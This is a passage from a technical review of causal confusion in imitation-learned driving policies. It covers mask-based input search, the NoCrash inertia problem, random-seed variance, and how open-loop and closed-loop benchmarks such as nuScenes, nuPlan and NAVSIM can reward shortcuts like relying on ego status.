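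When the policy was given history as input, it predicted the expert's actions more accurately but drove much worse, going about half as far between interventions and colliding nearly twice as often. This happened even though the training data included recoveries from random disturbances, the usual remedy for drifting off course.

De Haan and colleagues overstate these results when they call them "strong evidence" that causal misidentification is prevalent in realistic settings. The error ranges are wide and overlap for both interventions and collisions. Adding the road map, which does not show what the driver just did, raised the intervention rate as much as adding history did, so some of the harm may come from adding any input at all. The car's path conveys its speed and heading as well as its previous action, and nobody tested these separately. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the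 result to overfitting to the expert's data.

Still, only history improved prediction while making driving worse, as copying would. History had the same effect when Wang and colleagues drew the sketch with north at the top instead of the direction of travel, cutting the loss from 0.969 to 0.853 but raising collisions from 2.46 to 6.60 per 100 metres. The comparison makes copying a plausible explanation in a fairly realistic simulator, but it provides little evidence of how common copying is elsewhere.

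*DriveMLP* (2026) similarly reports that Diffusion Planner, a newer planner that learns by imitation, loses nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop tests when it receives additional readings of the car's own state. This too is a natural comparison, so it shows that the extra inputs did harm but not which rule the network learned from them.

### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which they find out which inputs cause the expert's actions and hide the rest. Each of the $n$ inputs is either a cause or not, so there are $2^n$ possible answers. They write each answer as a mask $G$, a list of ones and zeros in which 1 means "keep this input". MountainCar with the planted cue has three inputs (position, velocity and previous action) and therefore eight masks, of which (1, 1, 0) is correct.

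Training a separate policy for every mask would soon become impossible, so they train one network for all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets the hidden inputs to zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish a hidden input from a visible one whose value is zero. Each training example gets a random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the visible inputs. A single network can therefore act as any of the $2^n$ policies, depending on the mask.

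Since the recordings cannot reveal which of these policies is best, the second stage intervenes. If the task provides a reward, it works like this:

1. Draw a mask, favouring inputs that have done well so far.
2. Let the policy with that mask perform the task once, and record its total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts reward from the masks tried so far. This gives each input a weight $w_i$, which is positive if keeping that input tends to raise the reward.
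4. Repeat, then keep the inputs with positive weights.

In step 1, the probability of drawing a mask is proportional to $\exp(\langle w, G\rangle)$, where $\langle w, G\rangle$ is the sum of the weights of the inputs the mask keeps. The regression makes the search practical because, although 30 inputs allow more than a billion masks, it has to estimate only 30 weights and a constant. It assumes that each input adds to or subtracts from the reward independently of the others.

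The other version of the search uses an expert's answers instead of rewards. The learner first performs the task with randomly drawn masks and records the states it reaches. It then picks the states in which the masked policies disagree most. If every mask leads to braking in a state, the expert's answer there doesn't help choose between them. The expert says what to do in the chosen states, and the search favours masks whose policies choose the same actions.

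An Atari image has thousands of pixels, so hiding single pixels would be useless. For these games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a network called a β-VAE to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers from which it could redraw the picture. Its training encourages each number to describe a separate feature, such as the position of the ball. The researchers applied the masks to these numbers instead of to pixels.

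### What the search found, and what it cost

On MountainCar and Hopper, the reward-based search found the correct mask within tens of episodes (complete attempts at the task), and the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one that had never seen the cue. On the Atari games, the resulting policy clearly improved on the confounded one. In Pong and UpNDown it matched a policy trained on compressed images without the digit, although the compression itself reduced performance somewhat.

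De Haan and colleagues also checked what the mask had removed in Pong. They replaced the masked numbers with random values and redrew the picture with the β-VAE. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the digit changed or became unreadable. When they repeated this with a random mask that hid the same number of values, the ball and paddles changed as well.

The paper compares the mask search with two established methods. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) lets the learner practise and rewards it for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's. On Hopper, GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match the mask search's performance after tens of episodes, and on the Atari games it never did better than chance. DAgger, which asks the expert to label states the learner has reached, earned lower rewards than the query-based search with the same number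 of expert queries. To reach similar rewards, it needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

The query-based search was weaker than the reward-based one. It found the correct mask on both control tasks, but GAIL did better on Hopper with 1,500 episodes, and the queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. For example, a Pong policy can agree with the expert in nearly every frame and still miss the ball in the few frames that decide a point.

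These results are ambiguous evidence on whether explicit causal models are what helps. The search uses a simple causal model, a list of the inputs that affect the action. But de Haan and colleagues also tried starting from a list inferred statistically from the demonstrations, and this helped only in the early episodes on MountainCar. Nearly all the benefit came from trying policies out and keeping what earned reward. They show that this search is a small reinforcement-learning problem, so it is also a form of closed-loop practice. GAIL uses no causal graph, and its training curves with and without the cue did not differ significantly. In these experiments the causal model mainly made learning faster, because choosing among masks takes far fewer attempts than learning a whole policy by practice.

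De Haan and colleagues also tested random masking alone, training the same network with random masks but giving it every input at test time. Performance improved on both control tasks, but by much less than with the search. Of the three Atari games, only UpNDown improved.

The method also depends on having inputs that separate the misleading cue from useful information. To test this, de Haan and colleagues rotated MountainCar's three inputs as a vector, so that each new number mixed position, velocity and the previous action. This lost no information, but no mask could hide the previous action without also hiding part of the position and velocity. After 30 episodes of the reward-based search, the score was −145, compared with −137 for the unmixed inputs. After 20 expert queries, it was −165, compared with −140. MountainCar normally subtracts one point per time step, so with mixed inputs the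 car took about 8 steps longer to get out of the valley in the first test and 25 steps longer in the second.

Camera images are mixed in this way from the start, and the β-VAE separates them only partly. Park and colleagues tested the method on 27 Atari games with the planted digit, scoring random play as 0% and a human player as 100%. Without the search stage, it averaged 71.7%, slightly below plain cloning at 73.2%. They report that adding the search helped a little but did not change the overall conclusion, and they suspect that the compressed images caused the poor results. Their own method, which hides randomly chosen objects during training and does not try to find causes, averaged 105.6%.

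De Haan and colleagues never tried their remedy on a realistic driving task and list this as future work. On a road, the reward-based search would need a good simulator, because finding out that inputs such as pedestrians or traffic lights matter would require driving with masks that hide them. Speed is also difficult to handle because it is both useful and misleading, and a mask can only keep it or remove it.

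## The NoCrash study and the inertia problem

The experiments with planted cues gave networks an artificial shortcut, and the Grand Theft Auto comparison could not show which rule the networks had learned from the car's recent path. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues looked for causal confusion in a policy with only ordinary inputs: one camera image, the car's speed and a route command. They trained it on up to 100 hours of simulated driving. In unfamiliar surroundings the car often stopped and never started again, and more training data made this more common. Later researchers adopted the study's benchmark, its network and its name for the failure, the inertia problem.

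### The recordings and the benchmark

Codevilla and colleagues recorded a scripted driver for more than 400 hours in Town01, the larger of CARLA's two original towns. They filtered out simulator faults and duplicates, kept 100 hours and called them CARLA100. Most of their experiments use only 10 of those hours.

The scripted driver knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. It held 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed to about 15 km/h in turns. It began to slow when a pedestrian was 15 metres away, and stopped when a pedestrian or the car in front was within 5 metres. It never overtook or changed lanes. Codevilla and colleagues note that it stopped at red lights, unlike the expert behind the group's 2017 network. This made the recordings more realistic but added long stretches in which the car stands still.

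As in the group's 2017 work, the recordings include the expert's corrections after random nudges to the steering. Here, each nudge lasted between half a second and two seconds. Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, point out that such nudges simulate a car drifting off the road. The nudges never affected the pedals, so they gave the policy no examples of pulling away after stopping for no reason.

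The NoCrash benchmark has three tasks that share the same 25 routes and differ only in traffic. The Empty task has no other road users. In the test town, Regular traffic has 15 vehicles and 50 pedestrians, and Dense traffic has 70 vehicles and 150 pedestrians, according to *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues, 2023). The policy drives in Town01 and in an unseen town, Town02, under the four kinds of weather from its training and two new ones, both wet sunsets.

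A NoCrash episode succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a time limit. Any collision above a set force ends the episode as a failure, but running a red light does not count as a failure unless a collision follows. In the original CARLA benchmark, a car that reached its goal succeeded whatever it had hit on the way.

The time limit is generous on an empty road. According to *Learning by Cheating* (2019), it equals the time needed to drive the route at 5 km/h. The car therefore has six minutes to finish a 500-metre route that would take less than one minute at 35 km/h. A car that times out in an empty town has almost certainly got stuck or lost.

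### The network and its speed-prediction branch

The policy in the study, CILRS, extends the group's 2017 network, CIL. It uses a deeper image network, ResNet-34, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, to turn the camera image into 512 numbers. A small separate network turns the speed reading into 128 more. CILRS combines the two sets and outputs steering, throttle and brake.

It also has an additional output, the speed-prediction branch, which has to estimate the car's current speed from the image features alone. Training minimises both errors together:

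$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_1 + \lambda\,\lvert v - \hat{v} \rvert$$

Here $a$ and $v$ are the expert's action and the true speed, $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the network's estimates, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the speed error. Prakash and colleagues, who reused the design, give $\lambda$ as 0.008.

The branch predicts speed from a still image, without access to the speed reading that the network receives as a separate input. To estimate the speed, the image network has to detect features that usually accompany it, such as free space ahead, a curve or the state of a traffic light. The part of the network that controls the car can then use the same features.

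Suppose the car is standing at a light that has just turned green. Its speed reading is zero, which in the recordings nearly always meant staying still. Without the branch, the image network may never have learned to represent the light well, because speed alone predicted the action in almost every such frame. The branch adds a second training signal for representing the light, which gives the network visual evidence to counter the zero speed reading. It changes how the network is trained, but it doesn't remove the speed input, identify which cue is a cause, or add an explicit causal model.

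### Success rates

Each cell of the table gives the percentage of successful episodes, first for CILRS and then for the same network without the speed-prediction branch.

| Test conditions | Empty | Regular | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 97 / 92 | 83 / 72 | 42 / 28 |
| Training town, new weather | 96 / 98 | 77 / 69 | 47 / 27 |
| New town, familiar weather | 66 / 60 | 49 / 42 | 23 / 12 |
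| New town, new weather | 90 / 66 | 56 / 54 | 24 / 13 |

Codevilla and colleagues write that removing the branch lowers the success rate by up to 14 percentage points. That is correct for the training conditions, but their results show drops of 20 points in dense traffic in new weather and 24 points in the empty new town in new weather. In regular traffic in the new town and new weather, the drop is only 2 points. That is well within chance, because a success rate near 55% over 150 drives (25 routes, two kinds of weather and three runs) has a standard error of about 4 points.

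Dense traffic lowered CILRS's success rate far more than new surroundings did. On the older CARLA benchmark, with few other road users, CILRS succeeded on 92% of drives in training conditions and 90% in the new town and weather. In dense traffic on NoCrash, the corresponding figures were 42% and 24%. However, 100% is the wrong standard for judging those scores. When Prakash and colleagues ran a scripted expert on the dense task in the new town, over ten new kinds of weather, it completed only 43% of the drives, often because other vehicles blocked the road until time ran out.

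In the new town, the score on the empty task was also lower in familiar weather (66%) than in new weather (90%). *Learning by Cheating* reran CILRS on a later version of CARLA and found the same pattern, with 51% in familiar weather and 90% in new weather. Nobody has explained this, and it means that the score in "new town and new weather" cannot simply be treated as performance furthest from the training data. The dense-traffic score in those conditions also rose from 24% to 67% in the rerun, and only the change in simulator version and its traffic can account for most of that rise.

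### Counting cars that never restart

Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car had stood still, without trying to use the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They trained CILRS on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of recordings, four times for each amount. The share of episodes that failed because of inertia grew with the amount of data. In most scenarios, training on only 10 hours gave the best success rates, particularly in dense traffic and in new surroundings.

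Their breakdown of failures shows where the extra data hurt. On the empty task, with no vehicles or pedestrians to wait for, the percentages were:

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 97 | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| Training town, new weather | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| New town, familiar weather | 66 | 72 | 13 | 8 |
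| New town, new weather | 91 | 55 | 4 | 42 |

Almost the whole effect comes from combining the new town with new weather. The same weather caused no trouble in the training town, and in the new town in familiar weather the policy with more data did slightly better and timed out less. The pattern is similar in regular traffic, where more data raised timeouts in the new town and weather from 6% to 28% and lowered success from 57% to 43%. In these experiments, training on ten times as much driving from one town made a policy much more likely to get stuck in another town in wet conditions at sunset, so the common summary that more data makes inertia worse is too broad.

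Some of the harm from the larger dataset had nothing to do with inertia. In dense traffic in the training town under new weather, success fell from 47% to 38%, even though timeouts also fell. The policy hit other vehicles in 34% of episodes, up from 26%.

The fall in success also depends on how the network is initialised. When Codevilla and colleagues started from random weights instead of ImageNet pre-training, success rates were highest with 100 hours of data, though lower than those of pre-trained networks with less data. Inertia still grew with the amount of data. Evidently, a policy can get stuck more often and still succeed more often if it fails less in other ways.

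The study's figures on red lights are harder to interpret. In the empty training town, the extra data cut the share of traffic lights that the policy crossed on red from 47% to 27%. In the new town and weather, the share rose from 64% to 78%, close to the 82% of the 2017 network, which had no examples of stopping for lights. The 100-hour policy may have failed to recognise red lamps in unfamiliar streets. Inertia could also produce this figure, because a car that stops correctly at a red light and never restarts does not cross it, so the count omits the correct stop but keeps the lights the car ran.

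### Dataset bias and rival explanations

Codevilla and colleagues blame dataset bias. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, with a long tail of rare events, so the variety in a dataset grows more slowly than the number of frames showing the common behaviours. Waiting is one of those common behaviours. When they trained the small eight-layer network from 2017 on CARLA100, it drove worse than it had when trained on the older recordings. They concluded that it had fitted only the stretches in which the expert stands still at traffic lights.

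This explains why inertia occurs better than why it grows with more data. If the 100 hours of data have the same mix of situations as the 10 hours, the correlation between low speed and no acceleration is no stronger in the larger dataset, so something else must change with dataset size. The network may fit the appearance of Town01 more closely and rely on the speed reading where the streets look different, but Codevilla and colleagues did not test this.

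Recording in one small town limits what a policy can learn from 100 hours of driving. Town01 has 2.9 km of road, so even at an average of 10 km/h, 100 hours would cover each stretch more than 300 times. The researchers also noticed that the policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the recordings. Their result therefore reflects repetition as much as quantity, and 100 hours of varied driving might have had a different effect.

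Codevilla and López, who co-wrote the study, later wrote with Xiao and colleagues that the expert gets the state of traffic lights from the simulator. The camera's field of view, they noted, may be too narrow to show a red light when the car has stopped close to it. The image then contains no reason to wait, so low speed is the best remaining clue that the car should stay still. As with the drone footage that cannot show tail lights, more recordings with the same camera would not help.

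Xiao and colleagues then built a successor, CIL++, whose three cameras cover 180 degrees, compared with 100 degrees for CILRS. Like CILRS, it learned only by imitating recorded driving and received the current speed as an input, but its expert was better and more varied. They left out the speed-prediction branch because, they reported, the inertia problem did not appear. Image resolution, network design, expert and camera view all changed together, so it is unclear which change mattered. Still, a cloned policy with a speed input avoided the inertia problem without an explicit causal model or closed-loop training.

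A car can also get stuck because of a perception error. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that mistake part of the scene for a red light or a crossing pedestrian and keep the car stopped. This looks the same as inertia, but fixing it requires better perception, and weakening the link between speed and throttle would not help. This may be what happened in Town02 at sunset. The stop rate there depended strongly on the combination of streets and weather, so a visual error is at least as plausible an explanation as a learned link between speed and throttle, which should cause trouble in every town.

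The eight-second threshold can't separate these cases, and it may also misclassify a car that is behaving properly. Prakash and colleagues found that a policy that obeys traffic rules waits at a red light for five to eight seconds on average, so a car that is waiting when time runs out could count as an inertia failure. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a stricter threshold of 15 seconds at almost zero speed. It also warns that a policy that presses the throttle more readily gets stuck less but hits more cars. Cultrera and colleagues similarly say that the speed-prediction branch leads to a high collision rate, probably because it overcorrects for inertia.

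Causal confusion would have been easy to test directly in a simulator. When the car stood still at a green light, the experimenters could have changed only the speed reading, from 0 to 10 km/h, and checked whether the policy pressed the throttle. If it did, the low reading had been holding the car back. If not, they could have looked for another cause, such as the policy detecting a pedestrian who wasn't there or failing to recognise the green light. Codevilla and colleagues counted stuck cars but did not intervene on the speed input, so their results are consistent with causal confusion but do not establish it.

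### Random seeds and repeat measurements

Two networks with the same design and training recordings can differ greatly because training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, both of which are set by a number called the seed. Codevilla and colleagues compared two CILRS networks that differed only in their seed, in dense traffic in the new town and weather. One used more throttle and often ran into other vehicles, frequently from behind. The other completed more episodes but tended to stop when there was no danger, and timed out more often. A researcher who had trained only one network might have diagnosed a braking problem or inertia, depending on the seed.

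*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* measures the variation between training runs by training CILRS twelve times with different seeds. It reports a "variance" in success rate of 23% on the empty task, 26% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. With ImageNet pre-training, the figures fall to 4%, 12% and 38%. The paper interprets the largest figure as a change in success rate of up to 42%.

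These numbers are ambiguous. The variance of a success rate between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so 42% cannot be a variance on that scale. If the unit is squared percentage points, the standard deviation is the square root of 42, or about 6.5 points, which is much smaller than a swing of 42 points and closer to what others have measured. Prakash and colleagues retrained CILRS on 10 hours of new recordings with five seeds, and found a standard deviation of 3.4 points in dense traffic in the new town, under ten new weather conditions.

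Even under the milder reading, the smaller effects are doubtful. With pre-training, the standard deviation in dense traffic would be about 6 points, so the difference between two separately trained networks would have a standard deviation of about 9. The speed-prediction branch's gain of 11 points in dense traffic in the new town and weather could easily be due to chance. On the empty task, the standard deviation would be only 2 points. The branch's gain of 24 points there, and the fall of 36 points with more data, are too large to come from differences between seeds, unless networks trained without the branch or on 100 hours of data vary much more than those in the twelve runs.

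Choosing the best seed also inflates scores. Codevilla and colleagues openly reported the best of five networks on the older CARLA benchmark. The CILRS network in Prakash and colleagues' main comparison completed 26% of dense drives in the new town and new weather, while the five seeds averaged 14.6%. Weather mattered just as much. The same network finished 11 of 25 drives in one of the ten new weather conditions and none in two others, both rainy sunsets. NoCrash includes only two of these ten conditions.

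Prakash and colleagues also found that their retrained policies mostly failed by braking too little, which led them to hit pedestrians and vehicles or run red lights. Similarly, in Codevilla's results, vehicle collisions ended 37% of the 10-hour policy's dense episodes in the new town and weather. Inertia is thus mainly a problem on quiet roads in this benchmark. Braking too late could still be copycat behaviour, but neither group tested for that.

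The finding that more data eventually stops helping has held up better than the specific claim about inertia. Prakash and colleagues let the policy drive and added all the resulting data to the training set. In dense traffic under training conditions, the policy's success rate was 46% after each of the first two rounds and 36% after the third. They consider this consistent with the 2019 result and give the same reason, that most of the added data resembled what the training set already contained. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that open-loop error falls smoothly as a power law as data increases, while closed-loop driving does not keep improving. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy trained with DAgger in self-play, where it drives among copies of itself, overtakes behaviour cloning beyond 10 million steps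 of experience.

### Modular systems and the claim about causal models

Codevilla and colleagues claim that separating causes from correlations requires an explicit causal model or on-policy data, but their experiments barely test this. They trained no policy with an explicit causal model. One method in their comparison, CIRL, does collect on-policy data by practising in the simulator, but it appears only on the older CARLA benchmark. With traffic in the new town and weather, it succeeded on 62% of drives on that benchmark, compared with 90% for CILRS, which learned only from recordings. The remedy they did test, the speed-prediction branch, uses neither an explicit causal model nor on-policy data, and it worked well on the empty task in the new town and weather.

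The study's closest equivalent to a causal model is a modular system, which estimates specified facts about the scene and then acts on them. If such a system makes the car wait only when the light is red, the car will start when the light turns green, even though its current speed is zero. Codevilla and colleagues accept that modular systems avoid the inertia problem in theory. But they argue that these systems drive worse in unrestricted settings because the designers may have left out a cause, such as an unusual obstacle, and because the driving component cannot recover from a perception error, such as a missed pedestrian.

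The NoCrash study compared CILRS with two other methods, CAL and MT. CAL drives using a short list of scene properties, while MT learns both to drive and to label the parts of the image. In the new town and weather, CAL succeeded on 25% of drives on empty roads, 14% in regular traffic and 10% in dense traffic. The corresponding success rates were 57%, 32% and 14% for MT, and 90%, 56% and 24% for CILRS.

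The causes of failure only partly support the argument. On those empty drives, the modular methods got stuck less often than the worst cloned policy but more often than the best. CAL timed out in 11% of episodes and MT in 9%, compared with 42% for CILRS trained on 100 hours and 4% for CILRS trained on 10. (The published breakdown appears to swap the labels of CAL and MT, so these figures follow the success rates in the main results.) Most of the modular methods' failures were collisions with fixed objects, which ended 64% of CAL's episodes and 33% of MT's. An empty town contains few unusual obstacles that a designer might have forgotten. These cars were leaving the road, which points to poor perception or steering in an unfamiliar town. The results therefore don't show how a modular system would do if it perceived the road as well as CILRS did.

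## Later driving benchmarks and what their scores can hide

NoCrash tests a policy on 25 routes in two small simulated towns. Later benchmarks use recordings from real cities, staged emergencies and more elaborate scores, and researchers compare driving models mainly by those scores. A good score may mean that a model responds to the road and traffic, or that a shortcut, such as keeping the current speed, is enough to pass the test.

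### Steering error and driving success

A year before NoCrash, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well prediction error correlates with driving performance. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, varying the design, the loss and the amount of data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. At several points during training, they recorded each network's mean squared steering error on held-out recordings and the share of 25 trips it completed.

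Among the half of the versions with the lowest errors, the correlation between error and success in an unfamiliar town had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included the expert correcting disturbed steering, and to 0.77 when they included images from three cameras instead of one. Such recordings contain the kinds of images a policy receives after its own mistakes.

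An average also hides rare, large errors. Two of the networks predicted about equally well, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. When Codevilla and colleagues picked the network with the lowest squared error from each of 12 groups, they got the best driver six times. When they instead picked the network with the fewest frames in which the steering was off by at least a tenth of the expert's angle, they got the best driver ten times.

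These networks only steered, while the expert controlled the throttle and brake. They also received only one image at a time, so they could not copy earlier steering from past frames. Inertia and copying therefore played little or no part in the result, so a poor match between prediction and driving does not by itself indicate causal confusion.

### nuScenes and planning without cameras

nuScenes is a collection of about 1,000 short recordings, mostly from Boston and Singapore. Its planning test is open-loop. A model receives the sensor data and predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. The usual scores are the average distance between that path and the one the human drove, known as the L2 error, and the share of predicted paths that would hit another road user.

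In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network, which they call an "impractical toy", that receives no information about the car's surroundings. Its 21 input numbers give the car's last four positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two well-known camera-based models. Its collision rate was slightly higher than VAD's, 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of two or three test samples out of 4,819.

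Part of its success comes from inputs that hint at the answer. By convention, the command is "left" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. The past positions also come from the human driver. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, and the error was still only 0.35 metres. A fixed rule of going straight at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, lower than that of either VAD or UniAD when those models received no ego status. The car is driving straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data.

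The L2 error can even be lower for the worse driver. Li and colleagues added a score for how often the predicted path crosses the edge of the road. When they trained a simple camera-based planner to both plan and map the road, its crossing rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres.

These comparisons establish that nuScenes permits a shortcut. Whether VAD, which has cameras, takes that shortcut is a separate question, and answering it requires changing VAD's inputs while leaving its weights alone. Li and colleagues did this too:

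| Input to VAD | L2 error (m) | Predicted collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98% | 1.23% |

Setting the speed reading to zero produced about twice the error of halving it, as if the length of the planned path were proportional to the reading. Some dependence on speed is appropriate, since a car's current speed affects where it will be in three seconds. The small effect of blank images is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because driving safely requires seeing the road. VAD did use its cameras a little, as the collisions and road-edge crossings show. Because most samples are straight, the averages are a poor measure of how much it uses them in turns.

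*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, still lists nuScenes among the common benchmarks but treats open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators of driving quality.

### nuPlan's two rankings

nuPlan tests the same planner in both open and closed loop. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built it from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In the usual tests the planner receives a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images, so errors of perception play no part.

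In closed loop, each simulation lasts 15 seconds. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from traffic research that speeds a car up on a clear road and slows it as it nears the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay the recording. The score for one simulation is

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

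The multipliers $m_i$ fall to zero, or in some cases to one half, if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives against the traffic or makes no progress. The terms $s_j$ run from 0 to 1 and cover the time left before a possible collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A car that drives safely, legally and smoothly but covers only 60% of the expected distance scores (5 + 0.6 × 5 + 4 + 2)/16, or 0.875. If it drives into another vehicle, it scores 0. The score therefore favours driving slowly when a planner cannot determine what the traffic is doing.

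Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that open-loop and closed-loop tests ranked planners in nearly opposite orders. All scores here are out of 100.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, used as a planner | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a learned planner | 86 | 50 | 54 |
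| PDM-Closed, which picks the best of 15 rule-based plans | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which adds learned corrections to PDM-Closed | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open is a small network whose only inputs are the centre line of its lane and the car's own recent motion. It got the highest open-loop score of all the planners despite having no information about other road users. In closed loop, its small errors accumulated until it left the road. IDM's open-loop score was low partly because it sometimes chose a different lane from the human, though it then drove well in that lane.

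PDM-Hybrid makes the mismatch especially clear. Its learned corrections change only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds. The corrections doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. (PDM-Closed's own lead is flattering too, since it chooses among its plans with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's score.)

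A comparison by Dauner and colleagues shows the same pattern as in Grand Theft Auto V, where adding the car's recent path improved prediction but worsened driving. When they added two seconds of the car's own motion history to a version of PDM-Open that lacked the centre line, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 51 to 38. When the network had the centre line, adding history made little difference to either score. This suggests that the harm from history depends on the network's other inputs.

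### NAVSIM, Bench2Drive, HUGSIM and RealEngine

NAVSIM was a direct response to the nuScenes results. It uses recordings from nuPlan, discards scenes that a constant-speed rule could handle, and scores models with a short simulation instead of their distance from the human's path. In other benchmarks, the model keeps driving. The table draws on the descriptions in *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) and *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

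| Benchmark | What the model receives | How long it drives | Other traffic | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | Real sensor data and ego status | One 4-second plan, never revised | Replays the recording | PDMS, built like nuPlan's score |
| NAVSIM v2 | The same, then rendered images from near where the human was 4 seconds later | Two separate 4-second plans | Vehicles follow IDM | EPDMS, which adds lane keeping, traffic lights and driving direction |
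| Bench2Drive | Simulated sensor data from CARLA | 220 whole routes, with constant replanning | Simulated, with 44 kinds of staged situation | Driving score and success rate |
| HUGSIM | Images rendered from reconstructed real scenes | Up to 100 seconds, with a new plan every quarter of a second | Often includes inserted vehicles | HD-Score, adapted from NAVSIM |
| RealEngine | Images rendered from NAVSIM scenes | As short as NAVSIM, but with replanning | Replayed, with extra vehicles in some tests | PDMS |

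The first plan in NAVSIM starts from a real moment in a human's drive. In version 2, the second plan starts from one of several positions rendered in advance, so the model never continues from the situation its first plan produced. Only Bench2Drive, HUGSIM and RealEngine are fully closed-loop.

NAVSIM made the crudest shortcut useless. Continuing at constant velocity scores 20.7 on version 1, and a small network that receives only ego status scores 66.4. The leading camera-based models score about 94, close to the score of about 95 for recorded human drives.

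### Replacing the cameras with memories

Löwens and colleagues asked how well a model can score if it has information about the location but not the traffic. They started with DrivoR, one of the leading camera-based models on NAVSIM. DrivoR condenses its camera images into 64 vectors, uses them to generate a set of possible paths, and picks the path it scores highest.

The researchers ran DrivoR's image network over the training drives and stored the resulting vectors with the car's position and heading at each point. Their altered model, MemoryDrivoR, gets no images of the test scene. It looks up at most ten stored views from within 20 metres, each from a different drive, and a small network compresses each view to eight vectors. The planner, which they retrained for this input, then uses those memories and the car's ego status. Most of the memories in NAVSIM come from several weeks before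 or after the test scene. They can show the road layout, the crossings and how busy the place usually is, but not the cars and pedestrians in the test scene or the colour of its traffic lights.

The third column of scores is for DrivoR with neither cameras nor memories.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Ego status alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2, hard test set | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
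| HUGSIM, nuScenes scenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, ordinary closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, safety tests | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| RealEngine, two copies of the model interacting | 63.9 | 43.4 | 51.9 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

On both versions of NAVSIM, a model with no information about current traffic scored within three points of the same model with cameras. Even in version 1 scenes with a vehicle directly ahead, the gap was only 2.7 points.

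Löwens and colleagues attribute this to the ego status and the short horizon. If the human had begun to brake for a red light or a pedestrian, the speed and acceleration readings already show it. With a memory of a crossing ahead, the planner then has reason to keep braking, and the test ends four seconds later. This is the copycat rule from the traffic light example, except that the test always supplies the human's previous action rather than the model's. MemoryDrivoR also drove more slowly where traffic is usually dense. This lowered its progress score by four points, while its rate of avoiding at-fault collisions fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 98.3%.

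A model given a detailed map instead of the memories scored 86.6 on version 1. The model with memories scored 4.5 points higher, which may be because the memories contain information about how crowded a place tends to be, although the two models also encode their inputs differently.

There is no such help in Bench2Drive, because every scenario begins with the car stationary. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of the 220 routes, including all five in which another car joins a motorway just ahead, because always slowing down before the junction is enough to pass them. The largest losses were in encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, sudden obstacles and traffic lights, as expected, since the model cannot see them.

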